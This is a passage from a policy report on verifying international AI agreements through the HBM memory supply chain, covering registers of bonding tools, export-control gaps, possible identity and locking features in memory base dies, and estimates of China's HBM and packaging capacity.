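A different company, the Dutch firm Besi, leads in hybrid bonders, which join copper directly to copper. Besi has worked with Applied Materials since 2020, and DIGITIMES reports that Applied has invested in it. Their joint system, Kinex, holds up to six bonders and has bonded stacks of 16 or more DRAM dies, according to Applied Materials. SK hynix has bought hybrid bonding tools from the partnership, and Counterpoint Research's *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory* (2026) interprets the purchase as a step toward volume production. ASMPT and Hanwha Semitech also make hybrid bonders, and LG Electronics reportedly plans to mass-produce them by 2028. TrendForce's *Hybrid Bonding Leader BESI Reportedly Draws Takeover Interest; Lam, Applied Materials Rumored* (2026) relays a Reuters report of takeover approaches to Besi.

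The other tools have many more uses. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, make machines for etching vias and filling them with copper. Plating also forms much of the wiring in an advanced package, as An and Zhao explain, so owning a plating tool is not proof that a company makes HBM. The Japanese company Disco makes most of the world's wafer grinders, which thin many kinds of chip. Wafers as thin as those in HBM must be bonded to a temporary support, using machines from companies such as EV Group in Austria and SUSS in Germany. Camtek of Israel and Onto Innovation of the United States are prominent makers of packaging inspection tools. Advantest and Teradyne sell most of the testers, but their customers include makers of nearly every kind of chip.

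The table shows the estimated number of machines a secret program would need to make 100,000 accelerators like the B300 a year, assuming the earlier yields of 80 percent for memory and 90 percent for packaging.

| Tool | Main makers | Other uses | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC bonders for stacking | Hanmi, SEMES, ASMPT, Yamaha Robotics, Toray, Hanwha Semitech | Some processors | 2 to 8 |
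| TC bonders for 2.5D packaging | Hanmi, ASMPT and others | Server processors | 1 to 4 |
| Hybrid bonders | Besi with Applied Materials; ASMPT, Hanwha Semitech | Image sensors, stacked processors | None with today's methods |
| Via etching and plating | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Chinese makers | Image sensors, interposers | A few of each, for about 3 wafers an hour |
| Wafer grinders | Disco | Most thin chips | A few |
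| Temporary bonding | EV Group, SUSS | Image sensors, power chips | A few |
| Packaging inspection | Camtek, Onto | Most advanced packages | A few; fewer if the party accepts more faults |
| Testers | Advantest, Teradyne | Nearly all chips | About 40 to 50 for full testing |

Bonders are the best tools to register because a secret plant could not do without bonding. Testers are the only tool needed in large numbers, but the plant could skip most of the tests.

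### How much one missing bonder could make

The number of stacks a bonder can assemble in a month depends on its speed, its working hours and the height of each stack:

Stacks per month = dies placed per hour × hours worked ÷ DRAM dies per stack

SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* put the speed of an advanced TC bonder at roughly 500 to 1,000 dies an hour in 2022. If the machine works 80 percent of a 720-hour month, it places 288,000 to 576,000 dies. That is enough for 24,000 to 48,000 stacks of 12 dies before any losses, or the memory for about 2,700 to 5,400 finished B300s.

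Bonders in HBM plants probably stack fewer than 500 dies an hour on average. At $15 a gigabyte and 3 gigabytes a die, the $35 billion of HBM sold in 2025 works out to about 65 million dies a month. About 225 bonders could have stacked them all at 500 dies an hour. But Hanmi's revenue and market share imply total bonder sales of about $348 million in the first nine months of 2025. At $1.2 to $1.9 million each, that is 180 to 290 new machines on top of those already in use, though some machines may have been idle or newly installed. Speed also depends on the stacking method. Eitan's ASMPT paper, *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, explains that thermocompression with a film has lower throughput than mass reflow because it forms the joints one die at a time.

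Even at 10,000 stacks a month, one bonder could assemble the 100,000 stacks for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in ten months. At the speeds SemiAnalysis gives, the same job would take two to four months. At those speeds, the bonder could make the 1,000 stacks for a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a day. Packaging would take even less machine time. The larger run needs about 12,700 packages, each with two processor dies and eight stacks to place. Even at 50 placements an hour, a tenth of SemiAnalysis' lower figure, one machine could finish in under five months.

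A register therefore has to account for every bonder. To set a ceiling on undeclared output, inspectors should assume each missing bonder runs all month at its top speed. At 1,000 dies an hour, the ceiling is 60,000 stacks a month for one missing bonder and 300,000 for five. If every bonder is accounted for in an inspected plant, the ceiling on output from hidden stacking lines is zero.

Inspectors would also need to know each machine's model and number of bonding heads, because one machine can have much more capacity than another. In 2017 Hanmi introduced a dual bonder with about twice the productivity of its earlier equipment, according to 이 in *한미반도체, SK하이닉스서 감사패…HBM 10년 동맹 인정*. A Kinex system with six bonders could appear in a register as one machine.

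A register is much less useful for detecting secret production inside a declared plant. If 50 bonders work 80 percent of the time, their idle hours are enough for another 300,000 to 600,000 stacks a month. Inspectors could detect some of this production with a counter on each machine that records every die it places. The count would show if an operator had stacked dies that it reported as failing before assembly, but not if it had falsely reported good stacks as scrap, because the machine places the same number of dies whether a stack is good or bad.

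### What toolmakers know about their customers

Toolmakers often have staff close to their machines. Hanmi has offices in Cheongju and Icheon to serve SK hynix's HBM plants, and 이 reports that it has sold the company about 600 billion won of equipment in ten years. At around 3 billion won each, that is about 200 bonders, though older machines probably cost less. Hanmi also has subsidiaries in Taiwan and Singapore, and set one up in the United States in October 2026. *한미반도체, 마이크론 최우수 협력사 2년 연속 선정* (조, 2026) reports that the US subsidiary will supply and service Micron's plants there.

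A supplier that installs a bonder knows its serial number and location. The supplier's engineers can see on later visits whether the machine has moved and how heavily the owner uses it. Orders for spare parts also indicate use, because repeated heating and cooling eventually wears out a bonding head. Newer machines also collect detailed data. Applied Materials says the software in its Kinex bonding system traces individual dies and predicts when the system will need maintenance.

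Some bonder sales are already public. In June 2026, a regulatory filing showed that SK hynix had ordered 44.2 billion won worth of bonders from Hanmi for delivery by early September. Industry watchers estimated from the price that the order covered 15 machines and expected them to go to the M15X fab, according to The Korea Herald's *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4*.

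Companies listed in Seoul usually have to report contracts worth at least 5 percent of annual revenue, so smaller orders can stay secret. For Hanmi, the threshold would be about 29 billion won, and an order for nine bonders could go unreported. Hanmi has begun supplying 2.5D bonders to a Taiwanese foundry without disclosing the customer or the amount, and ETNews' *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급* (2026) relays an estimate that the contract is just below the threshold. Market research cannot make up for the missing disclosures. MarketPublishers counts 152 HBM bonders sold worldwide in 2024, while TrendForce reports that Hanmi alone could build 264 that year.

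An agreement could instead require toolmakers to report every bonder, whatever its price. They would first declare every machine they had ever sold for stacking or 2.5D packaging, and owners would separately declare the machines they had. Inspectors would compare the lists and check a sample of the machines in person. Suppliers would then report each installation, move, resale and upgrade, along with the placement count at each service visit. A plant that ordered far more spare parts than its placement counts justified might be passing them to a hidden production line.

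Suppliers could also require owners to renew a software key to keep a bonder working, and issue each new key only after confirming the machine's location. But owners might find a way around the lock, and older bonders may not have one. US export controls on hardware already cover the keys that unlock it or renew its license, as BIS specified in December 2024.

Memory makers would dislike depending on a supplier that could stop their production. In April 2025, the supplier Hanmi recalled about 60 engineers from SK hynix's plants, which was widely seen as a protest against SK hynix's purchases from Hanwha. SK hynix still began mass production of HBM4 that September, though it is unclear whether the engineers had returned by then. The dispute is a reason for the inspectorate, rather than the supplier, to have the power to refuse a key.

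### Gaps in export controls on tools

Export controls could provide the legal basis for a register, but they focus on tools for making wafers. The December 2024 US rule restricting HBM sales also covers certain etching, deposition, lithography, ion implantation, annealing, inspection and cleaning tools, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. That list does not mention bonders, and AI Frontiers says the controls leave out hybrid bonding equipment. Another new category covers tools designed for volume production, and the rule also restricts software for designing advanced packages, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A via etcher or plating machine is covered only if it meets the technical description in one of the categories.

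The rule extends to many tools made outside the United States. BIS tells exporters to treat a single integrated circuit in a foreign tool as a sign that the tool may fall under American jurisdiction, and almost any modern bonder contains one. The broadest restrictions apply only when the tool is in a listed category and a designated company takes part in the sale. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* counted 16 designated entities, including XMC, which is developing HBM. BIS did not add CXMT to the Entity List, which AI Frontiers attributes to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a company that depends heavily on sales to China.

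Japanese and Dutch companies are largely exempt because BIS leaves control of these tools to their governments. The Dutch and Japanese control lists focus on wafer-making equipment, such as lithography machines, and both countries still allow sales of some older immersion lithography machines to China. South Korea does not have the same exemption, but for sales to designated companies, BIS requires a license for Korean exports in only one of the tool categories, and only if South Korea has no equivalent control.

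In practice, Hanmi seems free to sell at least some packaging bonders in China. It exhibited two 2.5D models in Shanghai in March 2026 and said it would soon supply Chinese and Taiwanese foundries that had asked for them, according to ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* (2026). The larger model handles big interposers, which suits it to packaging accelerators.

American lawmakers have objected to these differences between countries. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that foreign toolmakers sell billions of dollars of equipment a year to Chinese entities that American toolmakers are barred from supplying. Lawmakers have since introduced the MATCH Act, which would expand multilateral controls, according to DIGITIMES's *US MATCH Act tightens chip tool controls* (2026).

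The omission of hybrid bonding may not matter for HBM for several years. ZDNet Korea reports that JEDEC is considering raising the stack height limit from about 775 to 900 microns. Memory makers could then build taller stacks with existing methods, which might delay the wide use of hybrid bonding by five years. Hanmi's target for hybrid bonding is 2029 or 2030. An agreement negotiated now could register hybrid bonders while HBM plants still have few of them, but it would have to include TC bonders from the start.

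Controls on new tools may have come too late for CXMT, which has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers. After that, the company should find it harder to expand or move to newer generations, but its existing machines will keep working. AI Frontiers therefore recommends pressing the Netherlands to ban the servicing of ASML's lithography machines in China. The United States and its allies could wear down China's bonders with a similar ban, but this would undermine a register, because the supplier's engineers would no longer visit the machines.

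### Machines that a register could miss

Bonders have uses besides HBM, which would make a register of them larger and harder to interpret. ASMPT recommends its Firebird bonders for CPUs and GPUs as well as stacked memory, and SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei tried thermocompression bonding for phone chips. Hybrid bonding has been used for image sensors and for AMD desktop processors with extra memory on top, according to Applied Materials' *Why the World Needs an Integrated Chiplet-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonder*. A party could therefore have a good reason to own bonders outside its HBM plants, and inspectors would need to visit those machines too and check what they were stacking.

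Old bonders are a greater danger. Hanmi developed its first HBM bonder in 2015, so some machines may have changed hands several times before an agreement begins. A worn bonder that places 250 dies an hour could still assemble 12,000 stacks a month. It might be too imprecise for HBM4, but a party could use it to make an older generation. If the original buyer reported scrapping such a machine, inspectors would need proof that it was destroyed.

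Second-hand sales within one country are especially easy to miss because the machine never crosses a border. US rules count a change of end user or end use as a transfer, but not a move from a warehouse to the plant the exporter originally intended the tool for. That exemption is sensible for licensing, but for verification, owners should have to report every move, because a bonder could sit in a warehouse for years and then appear on a line that inspectors had never visited.

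Chinese toolmakers are the hardest problem because a register of foreign machines would not include theirs. AMEC makes etchers for vias, ACM Research makes plating tools, and Piotech, a deposition specialist, has also developed hybrid bonding equipment. All three, along with the larger toolmaker Naura, had record revenue in 2025, according to index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. Naura's revenue rose from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. These totals cover every kind of tool the companies sell, so they do not measure the domestic share of China's stacking and packaging equipment.

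Chinese memory makers were still increasing their orders for TC bonders in April 2025, according to a Korean press report relayed by TrendForce. A TC bonder is hard to build because it must align dies very precisely and control their temperature. ASMPT is improving its bonders' placement accuracy from under 2 microns to under 0.8 microns for 16-high HBM4. A Chinese toolmaker could supply a line making older memory without matching that accuracy, and the line would need only a few working bonders. If China joined an agreement, inspectors would have to count bonders as they left Chinese toolmakers' factories, since no foreign supplier would have a record of them.

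## Putting identity and verification features in the HBM4 base die

A readable identity in an HBM stack found inside an accelerator could show which plant made the stack, which a register of bonders cannot do. The base die is the obvious place for that identity because all data moving between the memory and the processor passes through it.

### A base die with room for more circuits

Up to HBM3E, memory makers built the base die with a memory process, and TrendForce describes that die as a simple pass-through for signals. HBM4 doubled the number of data lines to 2,048. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* explains that a DRAM process could hardly fit the wiring for so many lines, so memory makers turned to the logic processes that foundries use for processors. SK hynix also wanted space for extra functions and for versions for individual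 customers, according to EDACafe's *SK hynix Partners with TSMC to Strengthen HBM Technological Leadership*.

TSMC named all three memory makers as HBM4 partners in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory* (2024). TSMC offered them a cheaper 12-nanometer process and a 5-nanometer process that fits more logic and uses less power. In the end, only SK hynix chose TSMC for its HBM4 base dies.

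| Memory maker | HBM4 base die | HBM4E base die | Later or custom dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm | TSMC, possibly 3 nm | Custom versions planned |
| Samsung | Own foundry, 4 nm | Own foundry, 4 nm | 2 nm for HBM5 and reportedly for custom HBM |
| Micron | In-house, reportedly on a DRAM process | TSMC | Custom HBM4E dies, also from TSMC |

Samsung (2026) announced its 4-nanometer die in February, when it began mass production of HBM4. DIGITIMES reports that SK hynix's die is 12-nanometer, but Nation Thailand's *Samsung wins ‘world’s first’ battle in HBM4 race* reports 14. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) is the source for the HBM4E and HBM5 process plans, and Design & Reuse relays the report about Samsung's custom die. According to Wccftech's *Micron Ships Industry’s Fastest 11 Gbps HBM4 Modules*, Micron's chief executive confirmed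 the in-house HBM4 die and the move to TSMC.

Micron is the exception to the general move to logic processes. Nation Thailand reports that Micron makes its HBM4 base die on a DRAM process. If so, a memory maker can produce one without a foundry's help. Foundry-made base dies are also expensive. TrendForce cites an industry estimate that TSMC's dies could account for up to 20 percent of SK hynix's HBM4 production cost.

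Customers should be able to order their own base dies from about 2027, when Samsung plans to ship its first custom samples. Tom's Hardware's *Micron teams up with TSMC to deliver HBM4E, targeted for 2027* suggests customers might ask for extra SRAM, compression engines or adjusted signal paths. A custom stack may work only with the processor it was designed for, which would make it less useful to a smuggler. But a base die that compresses data is more than an interface, so the US definition of HBM might not clearly cover the stack. A definition based on DRAM dies with vias would avoid this problem.

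### The identification already in the standard

JEDEC's HBM2 standard requires every stack to have a slow serial test port, called IEEE 1500 after the standard it follows. HBM has had this port from its first generation through HBM3, according to Cadence. The processor controls the port and can use it to check the connections to the stack, read its temperature, start a self-test or permanently repair faulty cells by blowing fuses. In HBM3, the port also gives access to the results of error checks, according to Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*.

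One of the required instructions returns an 82-bit identification record. Four bits identify the maker, with codes for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Another four give the manufacturing location in the maker's own code, and 16 give the year and week. A further 34 hold a serial number, which JEDEC defines as a "Unique ID per device". At the port's top speed of 50 million bits a second, the record takes less than two microseconds to read. JEDEC can change these fields from one generation to the next, so an agreement should specify which fields it requires.

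The serial number is the only identity feature in that standard. Most proposals for stronger ones concern processors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an international agreement on advanced chips that would start with unique IDs and a chip registry, then add custody records and random audits, and later add features in the chips themselves. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a CNAS working paper, describes location checks and usage licenses for AI chips. Secret keys, pairing and data counters in a memory stack are extrapolations from ideas like these.

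### A serial number

A 34-bit serial number has about 17 billion possible values, enough to number a million stacks a month for more than 1,400 years. How the maker assigns the numbers matters more. A forger can easily invent a plausible number if they are consecutive. If they are random and the register lists 100 million stacks, an invented number has a 0.6 percent chance of matching a declared stack.

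Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a more detailed number, which gives the die's lot, its wafer and its position on that wafer. The company records this number when it first tests the chip. If base dies carried numbers like these, inspectors could check the stacks against the foundry's count of base-die wafers. Each position on a wafer can yield only one stack, so if two stacks had the same number, at least one would be a forgery.

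Serial numbers would add almost nothing to the cost of a stack, but they are weak proof of identity. A party that made its own stacks could copy the numbers from declared ones. In a finished accelerator, the test port leads to the processor, so the processor's software could report a false number. Inspectors would need to control that software or read the number before packaging.

### A secret key or a fingerprint

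A secret key would make copying much harder. The maker would put a different secret key in each base die and give the inspectorate the matching public key, which can check the die's signatures but cannot produce them. An inspector would send the die a random number, and the die would sign it with its secret key for the inspector to check. A forger could not reuse a recorded signature because the next inspector would send a different number.

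The die could also derive its key from tiny random differences between its transistors. Some SRAM cells nearly always start up as 0 and others as 1, in a pattern that differs from die to die. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function. A few cells vary from one startup to the next, so the die needs error correction to get the same key every time. Because the die doesn't store the key, an attacker cannot read it while the die is switched off.

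A signing circuit would take up little of the base die. A 12-nanometer process fits about 30 million transistors on a square millimeter, so a circuit of 100,000 logic gates would occupy around 0.01 square millimeters of a die that measures roughly 141 square millimeters. Most of the cost would be in production, because the maker would have to enroll every stack, protect the enrollment equipment, and have customers qualify the new die.

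A correct signature proves that the die with that key took part in the exchange, but not where the die is. A computer in a declared data center could forward the question to a stack elsewhere. CNAS describes a location check for AI chips, in which servers in known places time a chip's replies to work out how far away it could be. Each millisecond of delay can add as much as 150 kilometers to that distance. A small signing circuit might take several milliseconds to produce a 512-bit signature. The signature would then take only about 10 microseconds to leave the test port, but the processor would have to pass it on to the network, adding further delay.

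*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting the private key as the main security problem for location checks on AI chips, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Similarly, a party that extracted a key from one HBM stack could use it in many others, although inspectors would notice if the same identity appeared in two places. If a whole product line shared one key, extracting it once would be enough to forge any stack of that type.

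Keys and serial numbers would identify a stack only if an inspector checked it. A party could install unregistered stacks in a hidden data center, and they would work normally.

### Pairing a stack with one processor

Pairing each memory stack with a processor could stop some hidden stacks from working. Stacks would leave the memory plant locked. After a packaging plant joined a stack to a processor, the inspectorate would issue a signed permit naming both, and the base die would release data only to a processor that proved its identity. This resembles the offline licensing that CNAS describes, in which an AI chip needs an active license to operate and uses up the license as it runs. A memory stack, however, would need to check its permit only at startup.

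A lock would protect stacks against theft between the memory plant and the packaging plant, and would make them worthless to brokers who remove them from old accelerators. But it would not prevent the use of DRAM dies diverted before stacking, because a party with its own bonders could put them on a base die that has no lock.

Testing creates a loophole because memory makers and packaging plants have to run a stack at full speed before anyone can pair it. The base die therefore needs a test mode, and a thief would try to keep the stack in that mode. The designers could limit testing to, say, 100 hours per stack, but the die would then need a clock or counter that nobody could reset.

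Faulty locks would also cost money. If one lock in 10,000 wrongly blocked its stack, about one B300 in 1,250 would be affected. Making the pairing permanent matters less, since the stacks in a failed package are normally lost anyway. Persuading the processor designers might be the hardest part, because they would all have to build the same exchange into their chips.

### A counter of data moved

A counter in the base die could record how much data the stack had moved. At Rubin's 2.75 terabytes a second per stack, a 64-bit counter would overflow after 78 days if it counted single bytes, but would last more than 13 years if it counted 64-byte blocks. The die must also keep the total when the power is off. HBM already uses fuses for repairs, and a blown fuse cannot be reset, so the die could blow one for each day's worth of full-speed traffic.

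An unchanged count between two visits would be good evidence that an accelerator declared idle had stayed idle. A high count on a supposedly new stack would suggest that the stack came from an old machine.

The traffic count would be a poor measure of training, however, because generating text takes far more memory traffic per operation than training does. An H200 generating text for one user could register 13 times as much traffic as one training at full speed, but do about one two-hundredth of the arithmetic. A party could also add unnecessary memory reads to make training look like something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that classifying a chip's work from its power consumption would be similarly difficult when a state is trying to deceive inspectors.

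### The base die or the processor

The processor is a better place than the base die for most of these features. It does the arithmetic that an agreement would limit, it can communicate over a network, and it often has security circuits already. CNAS says that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA have many of the necessary functions. Some companies can switch off chip features remotely through operating licenses, and others use hardware to check that a chip is running approved software.

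The base die is better than the processor for tracking memory, because a processor's identity can't help inspectors find a stack that never reached the packaging plant. One standard adopted by three memory makers would also cover accelerators from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. In a B300, inspectors could compare the identities of the eight stacks with the processor's identity and with the packaging plant's records.

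The strength of that evidence would depend on who makes the base die. TSMC makes SK hynix's base dies, so its delivery records would limit how many stacks SK hynix could enroll. Samsung makes its own base dies, DRAM and finished stacks, so inspectors would have to watch the enrollment themselves.

A third possibility is a separate security processor next to the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Nobody could retrofit a base die, because it sits under the memory in a sealed stack.

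### Stacks without the features

It is already late to add anything to HBM4. JEDEC published the standard in April 2025, according to Design & Reuse, and Samsung began shipping HBM4 about ten months later. Samsung also planned to send out HBM4E samples in the second half of 2026. New features might reach custom HBM4E dies, but HBM5 is a more realistic target for a standard that all three HBM makers follow.

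Until then, inspectors could rely at most on serial numbers. The same is true of HBM3E and older stacks for as long as they last, including the about 13 million that Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2024. An agreement that required strong identities only in new stacks would leave all the existing ones usable in hidden accelerators.

A party that made its own base dies could leave the features out. It would not need a leading-edge fab, since foundries can make 12-nanometer chips without EUV and Micron apparently uses a memory process for its base dies. Inspectors would notice the missing identities in a declared data center but could not check a hidden one.

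### Tampering and trust

CNAS points out that companies do not usually design hardware security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. A state could practice on thousands of stacks. It might start with the HBM2 standard's second test port, which has 60 connections and is meant for the memory maker, who decides what it can do. The processor can disable this port, but only until someone cuts the power. A base die with a secret key would need a way to close the port permanently after testing, for instance by blowing a fuse.

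A rival state would also have to trust a component that its model weights pass through. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device that was supposed to improve security but had a back door to private data. A Chinese laboratory would have good reason to suspect a similar back door in a base die designed in South Korea and made in Taiwan. It would also see a lock that depends on a foreign permit as a kill switch. American companies would be just as wary of a Chinese base die.

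The parties could publish the design and let each side choose dies at random, grind them down layer by layer, and compare them with the design under an electron microscope. If 1 percent of dies contained an extra circuit, a sample of 230 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of those dies. Analysts might still overlook a very small circuit, and the comparison would not reveal a deliberate weakness in the published design. The work also gets harder as base dies move from 12 nanometers to 3 or 2.

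States would probably accept a serial number more readily than a counter or a lock, since it reveals little more than when and where a stack was made. A counter would show how heavily a laboratory uses its machines, and a lock would give someone else control over them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technical features that are not ready. For HBM, inspectors could watch the memory maker write each serial number and then check it at the packaging plant, without relying on a secret circuit.

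## Estimating China's own HBM and packaging capacity

A party that makes its own memory stacks can leave out every identity feature, and China is closest to making its own stacks on a large scale. Chinese companies already design AI accelerators, make the processors and package them, but so far they have relied mostly on foreign HBM. As Chinese-made HBM replaces it, an agreement that monitored only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would miss a growing number of accelerators.

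### CXMT's fabs and finances

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, runs two fabs in Hefei and one in Beijing. Tom's Hardware puts each at about 100,000 wafers a month. CXMT is building two more, in Shanghai and Hefei, and is seeking money for another in Beijing. With all three new fabs, its capacity could exceed 600,000 wafers a month. The number of running fabs comes from filings and company statements, but the capacity figures and the information on new fabs come largely from anonymous sources. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that capacity will reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 500,000 by the end of 2028.

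Almost all of this capacity is used to make ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues calculate from CXMT's filings that DDR and LPDDR brought in roughly 99 percent of the company's $8.6 billion revenue in 2025, so its HBM sales cannot have been much above $86 million. At $15 a gigabyte, that would buy about 240,000 stacks of 24 gigabytes, enough to begin assembling 30,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

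CXMT's prospectus for its July 2026 stock market listing does not mention HBM. The company planned to spend 20.5 billion yuan on production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion on research. The omission is weak evidence that CXMT will stay out of HBM, because the company can easily fund HBM production from its profits. Its net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 132 billion yuan, nearly eight times the reported cost of the HBM packaging plant it is building in Shanghai.

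CXMT has a financial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that a CXMT wafer carries more than three times as many bits when it is used for ordinary DRAM, which also currently earns much higher margins. They expect the government to push CXMT into HBM anyway, and forecast that its HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

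### HBM3E at a yield of 20 to 30 percent

In October 2026, two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that the company had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. One expected limited production to begin within two months. The sources put the yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK hynix. One said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 in tests. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* names two of the designers testing it, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, and says they could use it in products in 2027. CXMT has not confirmed any of these claims.

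Wang and colleagues estimate a similar yield for CXMT's 8-high HBM3. They assume that 35 percent of the DRAM dies on a wafer pass and that stacking succeeds 70 percent of the time, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. They think a 12-high stack would have a lower yield. Their figure and the one from Reuters' sources may not be independent, since analysts and reporters often talk to the same industry sources.

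If CXMT raised its yield to SK hynix's 70 percent, it would get 2.8 times as many stacks from the same wafers, with no new fab and few new tools. Samsung's HBM4 yield rose by more than 20 percentage points in six months, but Samsung had already been making HBM for years.

Reports have tended to date Chinese HBM production too early. In 2024 Tom's Hardware relayed a DIGITIMES report that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM2 two years ahead of schedule. In late 2026 the same site reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. The Shanghai packaging plant has also been delayed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker gets $2.4 billion to build HBM for AI processors* gave mid-2026 as the start of production, but the target is now the end of 2026.

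Both reports give the plant's capacity as 30,000 "units" a month without defining a unit. If a unit is a stack, the plant could supply only 45,000 eight-stack accelerators a year, very little for an investment of about $2.5 billion. If a unit is a wafer of about 500 DRAM dies, a yield of 25 percent would give about 470,000 8-high stacks a month. The second reading is more likely because it also matches the 30,000 HBM wafers a month that Wang and colleagues expect by the end of 2026.

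### Huawei's memory and the smaller makers

Huawei has designed two types of memory but has not said who makes them. According to OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, HiBL 1.0 provides 128 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes a second for the Ascend 950PR, and HiZQ 2.0 provides 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026).

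Huawei calls both memories HBM, but Epoch AI thinks HiBL, the one in the 950PR, is closer to LPDDR. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor for HBM. Under the American definition, HiBL would count as HBM only if the modules on one accelerator together covered less than 800 square millimeters. Inspectors would have to measure the modules rather than rely on Huawei's label.

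No other Chinese memory maker is as far along with HBM as CXMT. XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output. YMTC, which mainly makes flash memory, tests ordinary DRAM on about 5,000 wafers a month and has reportedly set aside half of its third fab for DRAM. Fujian Jinhua makes DDR4 on a process several generations old, about 90 percent of it for Huawei. SwaySure is still building its first line, and Jim Handy, an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, doubts that the line could make HBM.

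Tongfu, a large packaging company, reportedly worked with CXMT on HBM2 samples. Its own filings mention only DRAM and flash packaging.

### Packaging plants

SJ Semiconductor is the main Chinese packager of AI accelerators. Its listing notice gives April 21, 2026 as its first day of trading in Shanghai. UDN describes it as the only company in mainland China that makes 2.5D packages with silicon interposers in volume. UDN puts SJ Semiconductor's share of the world 2.5D market at about 8 percent and Huawei's share of the company's revenue at about 74 percent in the first half of 2025. UDN does not give a source for either figure, so they may not come from the company.

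The company's accounts are a useful check on claims about Huawei's growth. UDN reports the company's results for early 2026, citing 盛合晶微's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), an unaudited half-year report. Packages that combine several dies brought in about 54 percent of the company's 3.4 billion yuan of revenue, but revenue from them grew only 2.6 percent from a year earlier. Epoch AI expects Huawei's accelerator production to nearly double in 2026. The slow revenue growth is consistent with that forecast if most of Huawei's growth comes in the second half, if other companies do more of the packaging, or if the 950PR needs less packaging.

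TSMC can process about 106,000 to 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026, and DIGITIMES' forecast implies about 7,000 more at ASE and Amkor. If SJ Semiconductor's 8 percent share applies to wafers, it would process about 10,000 to 12,000 a month. With 16 large packages per wafer and a packaging yield of 70 percent, that is 1.3 to 1.6 million finished accelerators a year. However, market share normally measures revenue, and SJ Semiconductor may charge more or less per wafer than TSMC.

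Chinese packagers are adding plants quickly. SJ Semiconductor began building a 9.8 billion yuan plant in May 2026 and a 10 billion yuan plant in June. The second, in Shanghai, is for stacked chips, as *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* (Li, 2026) also reports. *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai* (Shen, 2026) reports that JCET, another large packager, told investors it would spend 7.8 billion yuan on a plant in the same Shanghai district, with the first phase due in the second half of 2028.

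UDN expects much of the new capacity to arrive around 2028 and notes fears that some of it will stand idle. Idle packaging lines are a verification risk because a party could use them for undeclared production.

The table separates what companies have disclosed from what other people have reported about them.

| Company | Filings and company statements | Unnamed sources, press reports and estimates |
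|---|---|---|
| CXMT | Three running DRAM fabs; no HBM project in the prospectus | HBM3E yield of 20–30%; limited production by the end of 2026; Shanghai HBM packaging plant |
| Huawei | Two memory designs of its own | CXMT as a likely manufacturer |
| XMC | No confirmed HBM output | HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month |
| YMTC | Flash memory; two running fabs | DRAM tests; half of the third fab planned for DRAM |
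| Tongfu | DRAM and flash packaging | HBM2 samples with CXMT |
| SJ Semiconductor | Two plants begun in 2026; half-year revenue | 8% of the 2.5D market; 74% of revenue from Huawei |
| JCET | Shanghai plant, first phase due in late 2028 | – |

### Accelerators a year, 2026 to 2028

Published estimates of Chinese HBM output in 2026 differ by more than a factor of three. AI Frontiers' estimate of 600,000 accelerators holds only if its seven million "dies" are actually stacks, which is far more than CXMT can make. At eight dies a stack and a yield of 25 percent, seven million stacks would take about 450,000 wafers, or 37,000 a month all year. CXMT began 2026 at about 5,000 wafers a month and should reach 30,000 by the end of the year. Seven million individual dies would take only about 4,700 wafers a month, which is plausible, but they would supply about an eighth as many accelerators.

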